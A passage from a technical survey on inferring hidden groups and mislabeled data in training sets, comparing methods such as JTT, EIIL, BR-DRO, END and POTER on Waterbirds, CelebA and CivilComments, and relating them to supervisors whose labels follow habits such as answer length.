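More than half of the error set was therefore waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Enrichment makes this group look minor because it was already large. Someone who didn't know the groups would see that 72% of the images in the error set showed waterbirds, and might conclude that the model had trouble with waterbirds in general.

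CelebA's error set was even less like a list of images that conflict with the shortcut. Blond women made up about three quarters of it, 5.42 times their share of the training photographs. Only 24% of women and 2% of men in those photographs are blond, so a model that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone, and its errors would be all the blond people. The actual error set was about 85% blond.

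In CivilComments, the error set contained almost no information about the shortcut. Toxic comments were enriched 8.48 to 8.58 times, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments less than 0.1 times. The reference model had evidently labeled nearly everything non-toxic, so JTT gave more weight to the toxic class. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing the two classes gives worst-group accuracy comparable to that of group DRO.

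### Changing the members of the error set

Liu and colleagues altered the error set and retrained the student to find out which parts of the set mattered. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.7% to 80.7%. These images do nothing to discourage the shortcut, but they probably helped by giving the rarer class more weight.

Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. JTT's benefit therefore came almost entirely from how many images of each group it upweighted, rather than from which images the reference model picked.

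Liu and colleagues also tried a coarser swap, replacing the images whose background matched the bird with random images that also had a matching background. Worst-group accuracy fell substantially, and by more than in the finer swap, probably because the coarser swap removed most of the extra weight on waterbirds while keeping the number of matching backgrounds the same. About 97% of the matching images in the error set were waterbirds, while 77% of all matching images in the training data are landbirds.

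They also tried the partition that a perfect shortcut detector would produce. Using the true group labels, they upweighted exactly those images in which the shortcut conflicts with the label:

| Upweighted examples | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All examples that conflict with the shortcut | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| JTT's error set | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The perfect detector produced a worse student on both datasets. On CelebA, most of the conflicting examples are women without blond hair, who are already the largest group, so upweighting them does little to improve accuracy on blond men. A partition that matches the true groups poorly can therefore be more useful than an accurate one. Good worst-group accuracy is weak evidence that a method has found the groups, and even weaker evidence that it would find supervisors.

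### Validation data that names the groups

JTT's dependence on group-labeled validation data, mentioned earlier for Waterbirds, was even stronger on CelebA, and Learning from Failure had the same weakness. The table gives worst-group accuracy when Liu and colleagues chose the settings in each way:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
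|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Without the group labels, both methods did worse than the earlier ERM models, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Liu and colleagues had tuned those models for worst-group accuracy too. It still shows that the choice of settings mattered at least as much as upweighting errors.

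The validation set could be small. With a tenth of the Waterbirds validation images (119), JTT still reached 86.9%, and with a twentieth it reached 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 images were enough. However, the Waterbirds validation set has unusually many waterbirds on land, the group that matters, with 133 compared with 56 in the much larger training set. About 13 would be expected among those 119 images, and a random sample from the training distribution would need about 1,100 images to contain as many.

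*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) tested JTT without using worst-group accuracy to choose its settings. The authors trained small networks on fixed image features and selected settings by validation scores that weight each class equally. JTT raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 37.1% to 49.9% but lowered it on CelebA from 51.7% to 28.3%. The validation data may explain some of the difference. In Waterbirds, half of the validation images in each class have a conflicting background, so even a score that ignores groups penalizes a model for relying on the background. In CelebA, only 6% of the blond people in the validation set are men.

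EIIL has needed similar help. Creager and colleagues tuned it on CivilComments using worst-group validation accuracy. They also tested it on census data resampled so that 94% of men and 6% of women had high incomes in training, with the figures reversed in the test. EIIL reached 78.8% accuracy and ERM 31.1%, but Creager and colleagues used the test data to choose the best of 20 settings for each method, which they acknowledge isn't possible in real applications. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) accounts for this dependence by classifying EIIL and JTT as supervised by validation groups and listing them separately from unsupervised methods.

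Some newer methods do well without any group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) trains a model until it fits the training data, applies a fixed perturbation to the inputs and records which predictions change. The idea is that the model classifies examples consistent with the shortcut by a shared rule but fits the remaining examples one by one, so its predictions on those change more easily. Rebalancing the data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the true group labels. The method did not require choosing an early stopping point and used no group labels at any stage.

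Wang and colleagues collected published results and sorted them by how each method used group labels. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

| Use of group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| None | XRM with group DRO | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Validation, to choose settings | EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% | 67.0% |
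| Validation, to choose settings | JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| Validation, to fit the classifier | DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Validation, to fit the classifier | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Training data | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

XRM infers groups without using any group labels, yet it beat EIIL and JTT on all three datasets. Small differences in the table mean little because the experiments followed different protocols. ERM's accuracy on Waterbirds ranges from 57.3% to 74.9% across these papers, a gap almost as large as EIIL's improvement.

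The need for named validation groups is a weakness of EIIL and JTT in particular, since later methods have avoided it on these benchmarks. The later methods still need an assumption, because a method given only inputs and labels must treat CMNIST and MCOLOR alike, although the right feature differs between them. Methods do better on Waterbirds and CelebA if they assume the model will learn the shortcut more easily than the task, and researchers have known for years that this assumption suits both datasets.

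### How much of ProME's accuracy comes from its environments

ProME, which splits the data at the median margin, has the highest accuracy in the table on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It also uses group labels more than JTT does. After training on the inferred environments, Wang and colleagues freeze the network's features and fit a new final layer on validation data, giving each true group equal weight. They do this for several saved versions of the network and keep the version with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

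The new final layer comes from an earlier method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which infers no environments at all. DFR's published result on Waterbirds is 92.9%, only 0.2 points below ProME's. Wang and colleagues' own comparisons also suggest that the inferred environments contributed little to the final accuracy on this dataset:

| Version of ProME on Waterbirds | Before the new final layer | After |
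|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin in a separate reference model | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Split by margin, with no invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

The source of the partition made a difference of up to 12 points before the final layer was replaced, but afterwards the four versions were within 1.3 points of each other. The version without a penalty did as well as the others, although its training did not require the student to behave consistently across the environments. On CivilComments, the spread shrank from 10.0 points to 0.3, so ProME's large lead over DFR there probably comes from something other than the partition.

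The data used to fit the final layer mattered much more. With the same features, fitting it on validation data gave 92.5% on Waterbirds, and fitting it on group-labeled training data gave 73.8%. On CelebA, the figures were 89.4% and 87.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA.

They also measured how well the margins separated conflicting from matching images in the Waterbirds training set. The balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of conflicting and matching images placed on the correct side, was 0.74. The highest possible value is 0.76, because a median split puts half the images on each side and only 5% of them conflict. The score implies that about 96% of the conflicting images were in the low-margin environment. ProME's partition was therefore almost as good as a median split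 can be, but nine tenths of the images in the low-margin environment, which was supposed to expose the shortcut, were matching ones.

### The cost of wrong environment labels

JTT's error set was useful despite its low precision, but an experiment by Feng and colleagues shows that methods built around environments can be much more sensitive to errors in the partition. They started with true environment labels, corrupted a growing share of them and trained several methods on the result. They averaged worst-group accuracy over Waterbirds, CelebA, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and a dataset of 60 kinds of objects in various settings. Class-balanced training without environment labels reached 47.8%.

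| Corrupted environment labels | IRM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 55.7% | 62.5% |
| 10% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.6% |
| 20% | 50.1% | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| 30% | 46.2% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| 40% | 44.5% | 43.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 44.1% | 50.5% |

IRM lost half of its advantage over class-balanced training when 10% of the labels were corrupt, and all of it by 30%. At 50%, it scored about 5 points lower than training that ignored environments. Accuracy averaged over the groups changed much less, from 75.3% to 70.7% for IRM, so a developer who tracked only the average could miss most of the damage.

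The group sizes in Waterbirds help explain why small errors do so much harm. In this experiment, IRM and group DRO drew equal numbers of examples from each combination of class and environment. With correct labels, each kind of bird then appears equally often on land and water, so the background is useless for predicting the bird. If 10% of the background labels were flipped at random, the group labeled "waterbirds on land" would contain about 50 real ones and 106 waterbirds on water. In a sample balanced by these labels, the background would match the bird 84% of the time instead of 50%. With 30% flipped, it would match 93% of the time, close to the 95% in the original data.

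Random flips may do more harm than the mistakes in inferred partitions, which follow patterns. The extra images in JTT's error set were mostly waterbirds, which also needed more weight, while random flips mostly add images from the most common groups. Feng and colleagues also tried environment labels that five vision-language models had inferred from the images. With these labels, IRM scored about 2 to 5 points lower than with the true labels, a smaller drop than 10% random corruption caused. But the vision-language models were given the environments to look for, which a developer searching for unknown supervisors would not know.

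### Why backgrounds are an imperfect stand-in for supervisors

In these benchmarks, an example and its label are enough to identify the hidden group, as with a photograph of a waterbird on land, so a method could in principle recover every group perfectly. They may not be enough to identify a supervisor. In the running example, A and B often give the same label to the same answer, so even a developer who knew both supervisors' habits and shares could attribute only 75% of the labels correctly when B gives half of them, and 77% when B gives 40%. High recall on Waterbirds is therefore a poor guide to how many labels a method could trace to the right person.

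The rare examples in Waterbirds, such as waterbirds on land, also have correct labels, so giving them more weight teaches the student something true. When supervisors disagree, the labels that a reference model fails to predict may be false, and most of them are when B gives 40% of the labels. CMNIST contains wrong labels, but they are random flips unrelated to a labeler's habits.

Group size also matters. Mistakes from larger groups easily swamp a group that makes up 1% of the data, but supervisors may have similar shares of the labels, so the benchmarks may be too pessimistic. Suppose B gives 40% of the labels and a developer has a record of who gave each one, with 10% of the entries flipped at random. About 86% of the labels attributed to B would still be B's. Labels would match the answer's length 93% of the time in B's group and 53% in A's, compared with 100% and 50% in a perfect record.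 The difference that exposes B's habit would remain, but errors in the record would shrink it much faster for a supervisor who gave only 1% of the labels.

The validation data pose a more serious problem if their labels come from the same supervisors. In Waterbirds, the developer measures each group's accuracy against correct labels, so knowing the groups is enough to reveal a student that relies on the background. Knowing who gave each validation label would not be enough to reveal a student that has learned a supervisor's errors. Suppose A and B each give half of the labels. A student that follows the truth would agree with 90% of A's labels and 50% of B's, while one that follows length would agree with 50% of A's and 100% of B's. Both would have a worst-group accuracy of 50%, and the student that follows length would have the higher average, 75% to 70%. On a few hundred answers with known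 correct labels, the student that follows the truth would score 100% and the one that follows length about 50%.

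## Experiments that add wrong labels or measure difficulty

Most labels in Waterbirds and CelebA are correct, so a reference model's errors there usually come from a shortcut or a rare class. Labels from mixed supervisors are less reliable. Researchers have repeated the experiments on the same benchmarks with randomly flipped labels to test how well error-based splitting works when some labels are wrong.

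### What random flips do to the error set

Suppose the reference model for Waterbirds uses only the background. If all the labels are correct, it misclassifies exactly the 240 images whose background conflicts with the bird. If some labels are then flipped at random, each flip on a matching image adds an error, while each flip on a conflicting image removes one because the wrong label agrees with the background.

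| Labels flipped | Size of error set | Conflicting images with correct labels | Their share of error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 240 | 100% |
| 10% | 671 | 216 | 32% |
| 20% | 1,103 | 192 | 17% |
| 30% | 1,534 | 168 | 11% |

Waterbirds has 19 times as many matching images as conflicting ones, so if even a small share of labels are flipped, mislabeled images make up most of the error set. A reference model that recognized the birds perfectly would do even worse, because all of its errors would be on mislabeled images.

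In the colored digits (CMNIST), by contrast, most wrong labels match the color, so they don't show up as errors when the reference model uses color.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) tested JTT on a small synthetic dataset with a reliable feature, a shortcut, some irrelevant features and some wrong labels. JTT mainly upweighted the wrongly labeled points. The student used the irrelevant features to memorize those points. It also memorized the rare points where the shortcut failed, and kept relying on the shortcut.

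*Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how much wrong labels reduce accuracy on the image benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy after labels were flipped at random. END is the paper's own method, explained below.

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
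| Waterbirds, JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Waterbirds, END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, ERM | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, JTT | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, END | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

Ordinary training (ERM) was hardly affected, but JTT did worse than ERM on Waterbirds with only 10% of the labels flipped. With 30% flipped, JTT's average accuracy on Waterbirds was 10.7%, far below chance, so the student had apparently learned to give the opposite of the right answer. JTT's weighting would produce this result if the error set consisted mostly of wrong labels, because when 30% of the labels are wrong, any weight $\lambda$ above 2.3 makes them outweigh the correct ones.

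Training the reference model to resist wrong labels doesn't solve the problem. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out that a robust model's correct predictions still differ from the wrong labels, which puts those examples in the error set.

### Allowing only simple groups

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* proposes restricting which examples a method may upweight. Its method, BR-DRO, assumes that the groups worth finding are defined by simple features, such as background or lighting. Random labeling mistakes have nothing in common, so a simple rule shouldn't be able to pick them out.

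BR-DRO trains two models against each other. The learner does the task, and a second model, the adversary, gives each example a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out some details, the adversary solves

$$\max_w \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\Phi(x_i), y_i)\,\big(\ell_i - \eta\big) \; - \; \beta \cdot \text{complexity}(w)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the learner's loss on example $i$, $\eta$ is a cutoff, and $\Phi(x_i)$ are the learner's features for that example. The adversary gains by giving high weights to examples with losses above the cutoff and low weights to the rest. The last term penalizes complicated weighting rules. In practice, the adversary is either a linear layer with small weights or a small network that can pass on only a limited amount of information, hence the term "bitrate". The adversary and the learner take turns, with the learner training on the weighted losses.

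Without the penalty, the adversary could weight each example individually and choose those with the highest losses. An existing method, CVaR DRO, works in much the same way, minimizing the average loss on the fraction of examples with the highest losses.

On the original benchmarks, BR-DRO's worst-group accuracy was close to JTT's (86.3% versus 86.6% on Waterbirds, and 80.9% versus 81.3% on CelebA). When labels were randomly flipped, it did much better than JTT on both. On the synthetic data, BR-DRO upweighted only the rare points where the shortcut failed.

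The paper also compared the 10% of examples that BR-DRO weighted most with the true minority groups. By the end of training, BR-DRO had higher precision than JTT on both datasets and similar recall. Loosening the constraint brought both measures close to CVaR DRO's, so the improvement seems to come from the constraint. But the size of the minority groups limits precision, because the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds can make up at most half of the top 10%, and the blond men in CelebA at most 9%.

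Limiting the adversary to simple groups does not always stop it from singling out mislabeled examples, because it sees the label as well as the features. If the features already show which bird is in the picture, "labeled a waterbird but looks like a landbird" is also a simple rule, and it picks out exactly the mislabeled examples. The constraint can therefore exclude those examples only if the shortcut is much easier to read from the features than the correct answer. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* acknowledges that if the adversary can separate the mislabeled examples despite the constraint, they will dominate the worst-case loss and the learner will memorize them.

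### Replacing the error signal

END, the method from Oh and colleagues, selects the examples about which a first model is most uncertain. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x) \log p_k(x)$$

which is highest when the model finds every class equally likely. The given label doesn't appear in this formula, so flipping an example's label doesn't directly change its score. In a simplified model with yes-or-no features, Oh and colleagues proved that highly uncertain examples tend to be ones that the shortcut fails to classify. They also proved that these examples are no more likely than average to have a wrong label, whereas examples with a high loss are more likely to.

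Real networks complicate this because they can memorize wrong labels, which raises the entropy of those examples, and because they are often overconfident. END therefore penalizes overconfidence, averages the predictions of several versions of the network, and uses a loss function that resists wrong labels. With 30% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, up to 30% of the images END selected came from the minority groups, which make up 5% of the data. If 30% of those minority images had wrong labels, about 21% of the selected images were conflicting images with correct labels. With a reference model that relied entirely on the background, that share would be only 11%.

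Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, instead use a small trusted set to decide how much each training example should count. They train a network normally, freeze its features, and refit only the final layer on training examples they had held out. For each held-out example, an influence function estimates how the loss on the trusted set would change if that example had slightly more weight:

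$$I_i = -\nabla R_{\text{trusted}}^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla \ell_i$$

In this formula, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, and $\nabla R_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. If $I_i$ is negative, giving example $i$ more weight should lower the trusted loss, so the method increases its weight. It then refits the final layer and repeats these steps, concentrating on the trusted groups with the highest losses.

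Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels, and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly. Almost all the mislabeled minority examples received weights near zero. But this was an easier test than END's, because the flips affected only the held-out examples (the suggested share is 10% of the training data) and the trusted labels stayed correct.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* flipped labels throughout the training set. Its method, POTER, builds a reference set mostly or entirely from trusted validation examples in the minority groups. It then matches the training data to this reference set so that the total difference in features between matched examples is as small as possible. Each training example gets a score $f_i$ for how much this total would increase if the example had more weight. POTER sets the weights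 in proportion to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how strongly they vary.

POTER compares each image only with reference images that have the same label. If someone has labeled a landbird a waterbird, POTER compares the image with real waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because it doesn't look like them. The table gives worst-group accuracy and includes kNN-RAD, a method from Stromberg and colleagues that replaces each label with the majority label among the most similar examples before looking for errors.

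| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, kNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, kNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Group DRO had the true groups for the training data, so its collapse can't be due to a bad partition. In theory, flipping labels at the same rate in every group shouldn't change which classifier is best, because most labels in each group are still correct. The collapse probably comes from the small groups. With 30% of labels flipped, about 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land have the wrong label. Group DRO focuses on the worst-off group, so it pushes the network to memorize those 17. So even a perfect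 record of who gave each label might not be enough to make group DRO work if some labels were given carelessly.

### Telling hard examples from mislabeled ones

A model can also misclassify a correctly labeled example because the example is hard. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) varied the strength of the shortcut in Waterbirds. They refit a network's final layer on a balanced selection of images that the network had classified correctly and incorrectly. When the background matched the bird 90% of the time, choosing the misclassified images with the highest loss instead of random ones raised worst-group accuracy from 80.4% to 86.5%. When the background matched only 70% of the time, the same choice lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.7% to 79.7%. Ghaznavi and colleagues suggest that with a weak shortcut, images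 are often misclassified for reasons unrelated to the background. The shortcut in the running example is about as weak, since labels match the answer's length only 70 to 75% of the time.

Several methods try to separate hard examples from mislabeled ones using training dynamics, meaning how a model's predictions for an example change during training.

**Dataset cartography.** Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability that the model gives to an example's label after each epoch. The average of these probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*:

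$$\hat\mu_i = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} \big(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat\mu_i\big)^2}$$

Examples with high variability are "ambiguous," and those with low confidence and low variability are "hard-to-learn." To test whether the hard-to-learn examples were mislabeled, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of commonsense puzzles about whom or what a sentence refers to. They flipped labels only on examples that the model found easy. A simple classifier that used only confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly, but wrong labels on easy examples are unusually easy to detect.

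The classifier was less precise on the original labels. When two of the authors relabeled some examples, 67% of those it had flagged in WinoGrande were mislabeled or too ambiguous to judge, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence was also associated with disagreement among SNLI's human annotators. So low confidence can mean a wrong label or a question that competent people answer differently. Hard-to-learn examples can also be valuable. A model trained only on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a separate test, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all of it.

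**Area under the margin.** Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, compare the model's raw score $z$ for the given label with its highest score for any other label, and average the difference over training:

$$\text{AUM}_i = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( z^{(t)}_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{k \neq y_i} z^{(t)}_k(x_i) \Big)$$

If someone labels a picture of a bird "dog," the other bird pictures push the model towards "bird" while this one pushes it towards "dog." The picture's margin therefore tends to stay negative until the model memorizes the picture. To decide how low a margin must be to be suspicious, Pleiss and colleagues relabel some examples as an invented extra class, so that their labels are all wrong, and measure their margins.

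With many labels flipped at random, the method's precision and recall were both at least 90%. It did worst on datasets with many classes and few flips. A negative margin alone is a poor sign of a wrong label. When 40% of the labels were wrong in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labeled images had negative margins. A correctly labeled picture of a rare dog breed can look mislabeled because few similar pictures support its label. Missing a wrong label is the more important mistake when inferring supervisors. If a supervisor mislabels many similar examples in the same way, those examples support one another, and their margins can be high.

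**Second-split forgetting.** Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divide the training data in half. They train a network on the first half until it fits every label, then continue training it on only the second half and record when it permanently stops predicting each first-half example's label.

In their experiments, the network forgot mislabeled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and complex ones hardly ever. They proved a version of this for a simple linear model. The second half of the data contains many correctly labeled examples similar to the mislabeled one, and these push the model's prediction for it towards the correct label. It contains nothing like the rare example, so nothing pushes that prediction either way.

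With 10% of the labels flipped in CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, forgetting time ranked a mislabeled image as more suspicious than a correctly labeled one 94% of the time, compared with 74% for the time taken to learn the image. But on CIFAR-100, the best measure from the first round of training did better (90%) than forgetting time (87%). The results depend on the learning rate in the second round, because a network that changes very slowly may forget nothing.

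When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, it quickly forgot airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. Fast forgetting can therefore mean either that a label is wrong or that it is correct but conflicts with a shortcut, such as classifying by background color. JTT's error set also mixes these two cases.

**Signed entropy.** Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, found that uncertainty remains high for mislabeled medical images, which conflicts with END's use of it to find correctly labeled minority examples. They also show two images of moles, one mislabeled and one merely hard, whose entropy curves are almost identical. Their method therefore adds a sign to the entropy and sums over training:

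$$\text{SEI}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_i^{(t)} H^{(t)}(x_i), \qquad s_i^{(t)} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction matches the given label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hard images with correct labels usually start with negative values and later turn positive, while mislabeled ones mostly stay negative. A hard image that the model never learns would also stay negative. Oddly, the formula also gives a confident contradiction less weight than a hesitant one, because entropy is low when the model is confident.

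*LiLAW* (2025) learns separate weights for easy, moderate and hard examples. On a version of CIFAR-100 with wrong labels, the paper presents the 25 images with the highest "hard" weights as mislabeled, and the model increasingly predicted their true classes. So an image can count as hard simply because its label is wrong.

### Careless supervisors and consistent ones

Careless supervisors make errors that look much like random label flips. Suppose A labels half of the 1,000 answers in the running example, and a careless supervisor, D, labels the rest. A is right 90% of the time and D 60%, with all mistakes scattered at random. That gives 250 wrong labels, 50 from A and 200 from D. A reference model that follows the truth puts exactly these in its error set, so the set has 80% precision for D and an enrichment of 1.6, out of a possible 2. The set matches D fairly well, but if JTT upweighted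 it with $\lambda$ above 3, the student would learn to contradict the truth.

BR-DRO should do better for the student if correctness is hard to predict from the features, because then no simple rule predicts D's mistakes. But for the same reason, BR-DRO can't identify D. D's correct labels look like A's, and the wrong ones follow no pattern. A single supervisor who was right 75% of the time would produce the same data.

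A consistent habit has nearly the opposite effect. Supervisor B follows length and gives 40% of the labels. Suppose a network has learned how common each label is for each kind of answer, without memorizing individual labels.

| Kind of label | From A | From B | Probability the network gives this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, length and correctness agree | 270 | 200 | 94% |
| False, length and correctness agree | 30 | 0 | 6% |
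| True, length and correctness clash | 270 | 0 | 54% |
| False, length and correctness clash | 30 | 200 | 46% |

When the labels are ranked by confidence or margin, the most suspicious are 30 of A's slips. Deleting them would remove none of B's labels and raise B's share of the data from 40% to 41%. B's 200 false labels look almost as plausible as the true labels on similar answers. When B gives half of the labels, the probabilities for clashing answers become 45% for true labels and 55% for false ones, so the true labels look more suspicious.

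END would select the clashing answers, where the network is least certain. This would help find where the supervisors differ, but entropy does not depend on the label, so the selected group would contain A's and B's labels in the same proportions as the full data.

BR-DRO's constraint no longer stops the adversary from upweighting wrong labels, because B's habit is a simple rule. Suppose B gives 40% of the labels, the learner follows the truth, and the adversary can use only length and the label. Labels that match length are false 33% of the time, compared with 10% for the others, so with a suitable cutoff the adversary would upweight all 700 labels that match length. This group contains all of B's labels, which make up 57% of it, whereas JTT's error set contains only half of B's labels. However, giving the group even 1.2 times the usual weight would make the student follow length on clashing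 answers.

One POTER experiment comes close to this situation by flipping labels only in the minority groups, which for Waterbirds are the images whose background conflicts with the bird. A supervisor who labeled birds by their background would make exactly these mistakes. Flipping 60% of those minority-group labels is like having this supervisor give 60% of all the labels and a perfect one give the rest.

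Only 3% of Waterbirds labels were then wrong, but kNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 7.5%, compared with 68.9% when 30% of the labels were wrong at random. A majority vote among similar images can correct scattered mistakes, but not a mistake that most of those images share. POTER still reached 78.3%, using validation images whose labels and groups were known to be correct.

Error-based splitting might handle this kind of mistake better than random flips. A reference model that relied on the background would predict every wrong label, so its errors would be the 96 conflicting images that were still labeled correctly. Those 96 labels would all come from the truthful supervisor but make up only 5% of that supervisor's labels. If the reference model recognized the birds instead, its errors would be the 144 wrong labels, all from the other supervisor.

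A simple pattern in the errors can come from answers that are hard to judge, rather than from one supervisor's habit. If some answers contain long proofs that nobody can follow, every supervisor guesses. "Contains a proof" is as simple a rule as "is long," so BR-DRO's adversary could upweight those answers just as easily. A developer who knows whether some of the proofs are correct could check which kind of mistake is more common. Supervisors who guess accept wrong proofs and reject right ones about equally often, while a habit of trusting proofs leads mainly to mistakes of the first kind. As with length, though, several supervisors might share that habit.

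## Data in which the labelers are known

Some datasets record who gave each label, but no study appears to have hidden those names, run EIIL, JTT or a similar method, and compared the inferred groups with the names. The nearest published checks compare inferred groups with kinds of examples rather than with labelers. For example, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) measured how unevenly EIIL split each class's minority images between its two environments. The split was clearly uneven in most cases, but the minority groups were defined by features such as backgrounds, and all the datasets were standard image benchmarks.

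The studies that use known labelers had other aims, but they provide some evidence on how useful a record of the labelers is and how to separate a labeler's habits from the difficulty of the examples.

### Simulated labelers

In *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, Dawson and Polikar measured how much it helps to know who labeled what when each example has only one label. They used two sets of digit images, MNIST (handwriting) and SVHN (house numbers). Each labeler was a neural network trained on its own small sample of correctly labeled images. The ten MNIST labelers were wrong about 7.6% of the time, and the five SVHN labelers about 9%. Dawson and Polikar made some labelers adversarial by having them give their second choice of digit instead of their first. Images were assigned to labelers at random, so no labeler had a harder set than the others.

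Three existing methods for noisy labels, including one called DivideMix, received the pooled labels without names. Dawson and Polikar's own method used the names in three steps:

1. Train a separate model of each labeler, using that labeler's labels and everyone else's images without their labels.
2. Use these models to predict how each labeler would have labeled the other images, and combine the answers into one label per image.
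3. Train the student on the combined labels with DivideMix.

In one experiment, nine honest labelers gave 1,000 MNIST labels each, while a single adversary gave up to 49,000, or 84% of the total. The adversary's share also reached 84% on SVHN. The three methods that didn't use the labelers' names failed as this share grew, but the method that used them stayed accurate throughout. Its second step takes only one answer in ten from the adversary (one in five on SVHN), however many labels the adversary gave. Because both sides of the comparison used DivideMix, the improvement must come from the steps that use the names.

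In another experiment, every labeler gave the same number of labels and the number of adversaries varied. The method that used labelers' names tolerated more adversaries than the others, but it also failed when there were too many. A method can use names to group labels by labeler, but it still has to infer which labelers to trust.

Dawson and Polikar did not try to infer the labelers' names. On the flooded data, a reference model would presumably learn the adversary's answers, so JTT's error set would consist mostly of honest labels. If the adversary had given only a few of the labels, the error set would consist mostly of false ones. The same reversal occurs in the running example when B's share of the labels changes.

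### Recognizing annotators by their writing

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant tried to identify the annotators of three language datasets, who had written the examples themselves. They trained BERT, a language model, to identify the writer of each example as one of the five most productive annotators or someone else. They also tested whether BERT did the original task better when it received the annotator's name as an extra input. They measured recognition of annotators by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

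| Dataset | Annotators | Examples | Recognition (F1) | Task accuracy without names | Task accuracy with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 380 | 402,517 | Below 0.5 | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 5,457 | 0.8 for the top annotator | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 11,096 | 0.76 to 0.91 | 53.6% | 55.3% |

Giving the model the annotators' names improved accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance ($p = 0.12$). The annotators' habits also made it harder for the model to handle examples from new annotators. When Geva and colleagues held out all the examples from five less productive OpenBookQA annotators, accuracy on those examples was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size.

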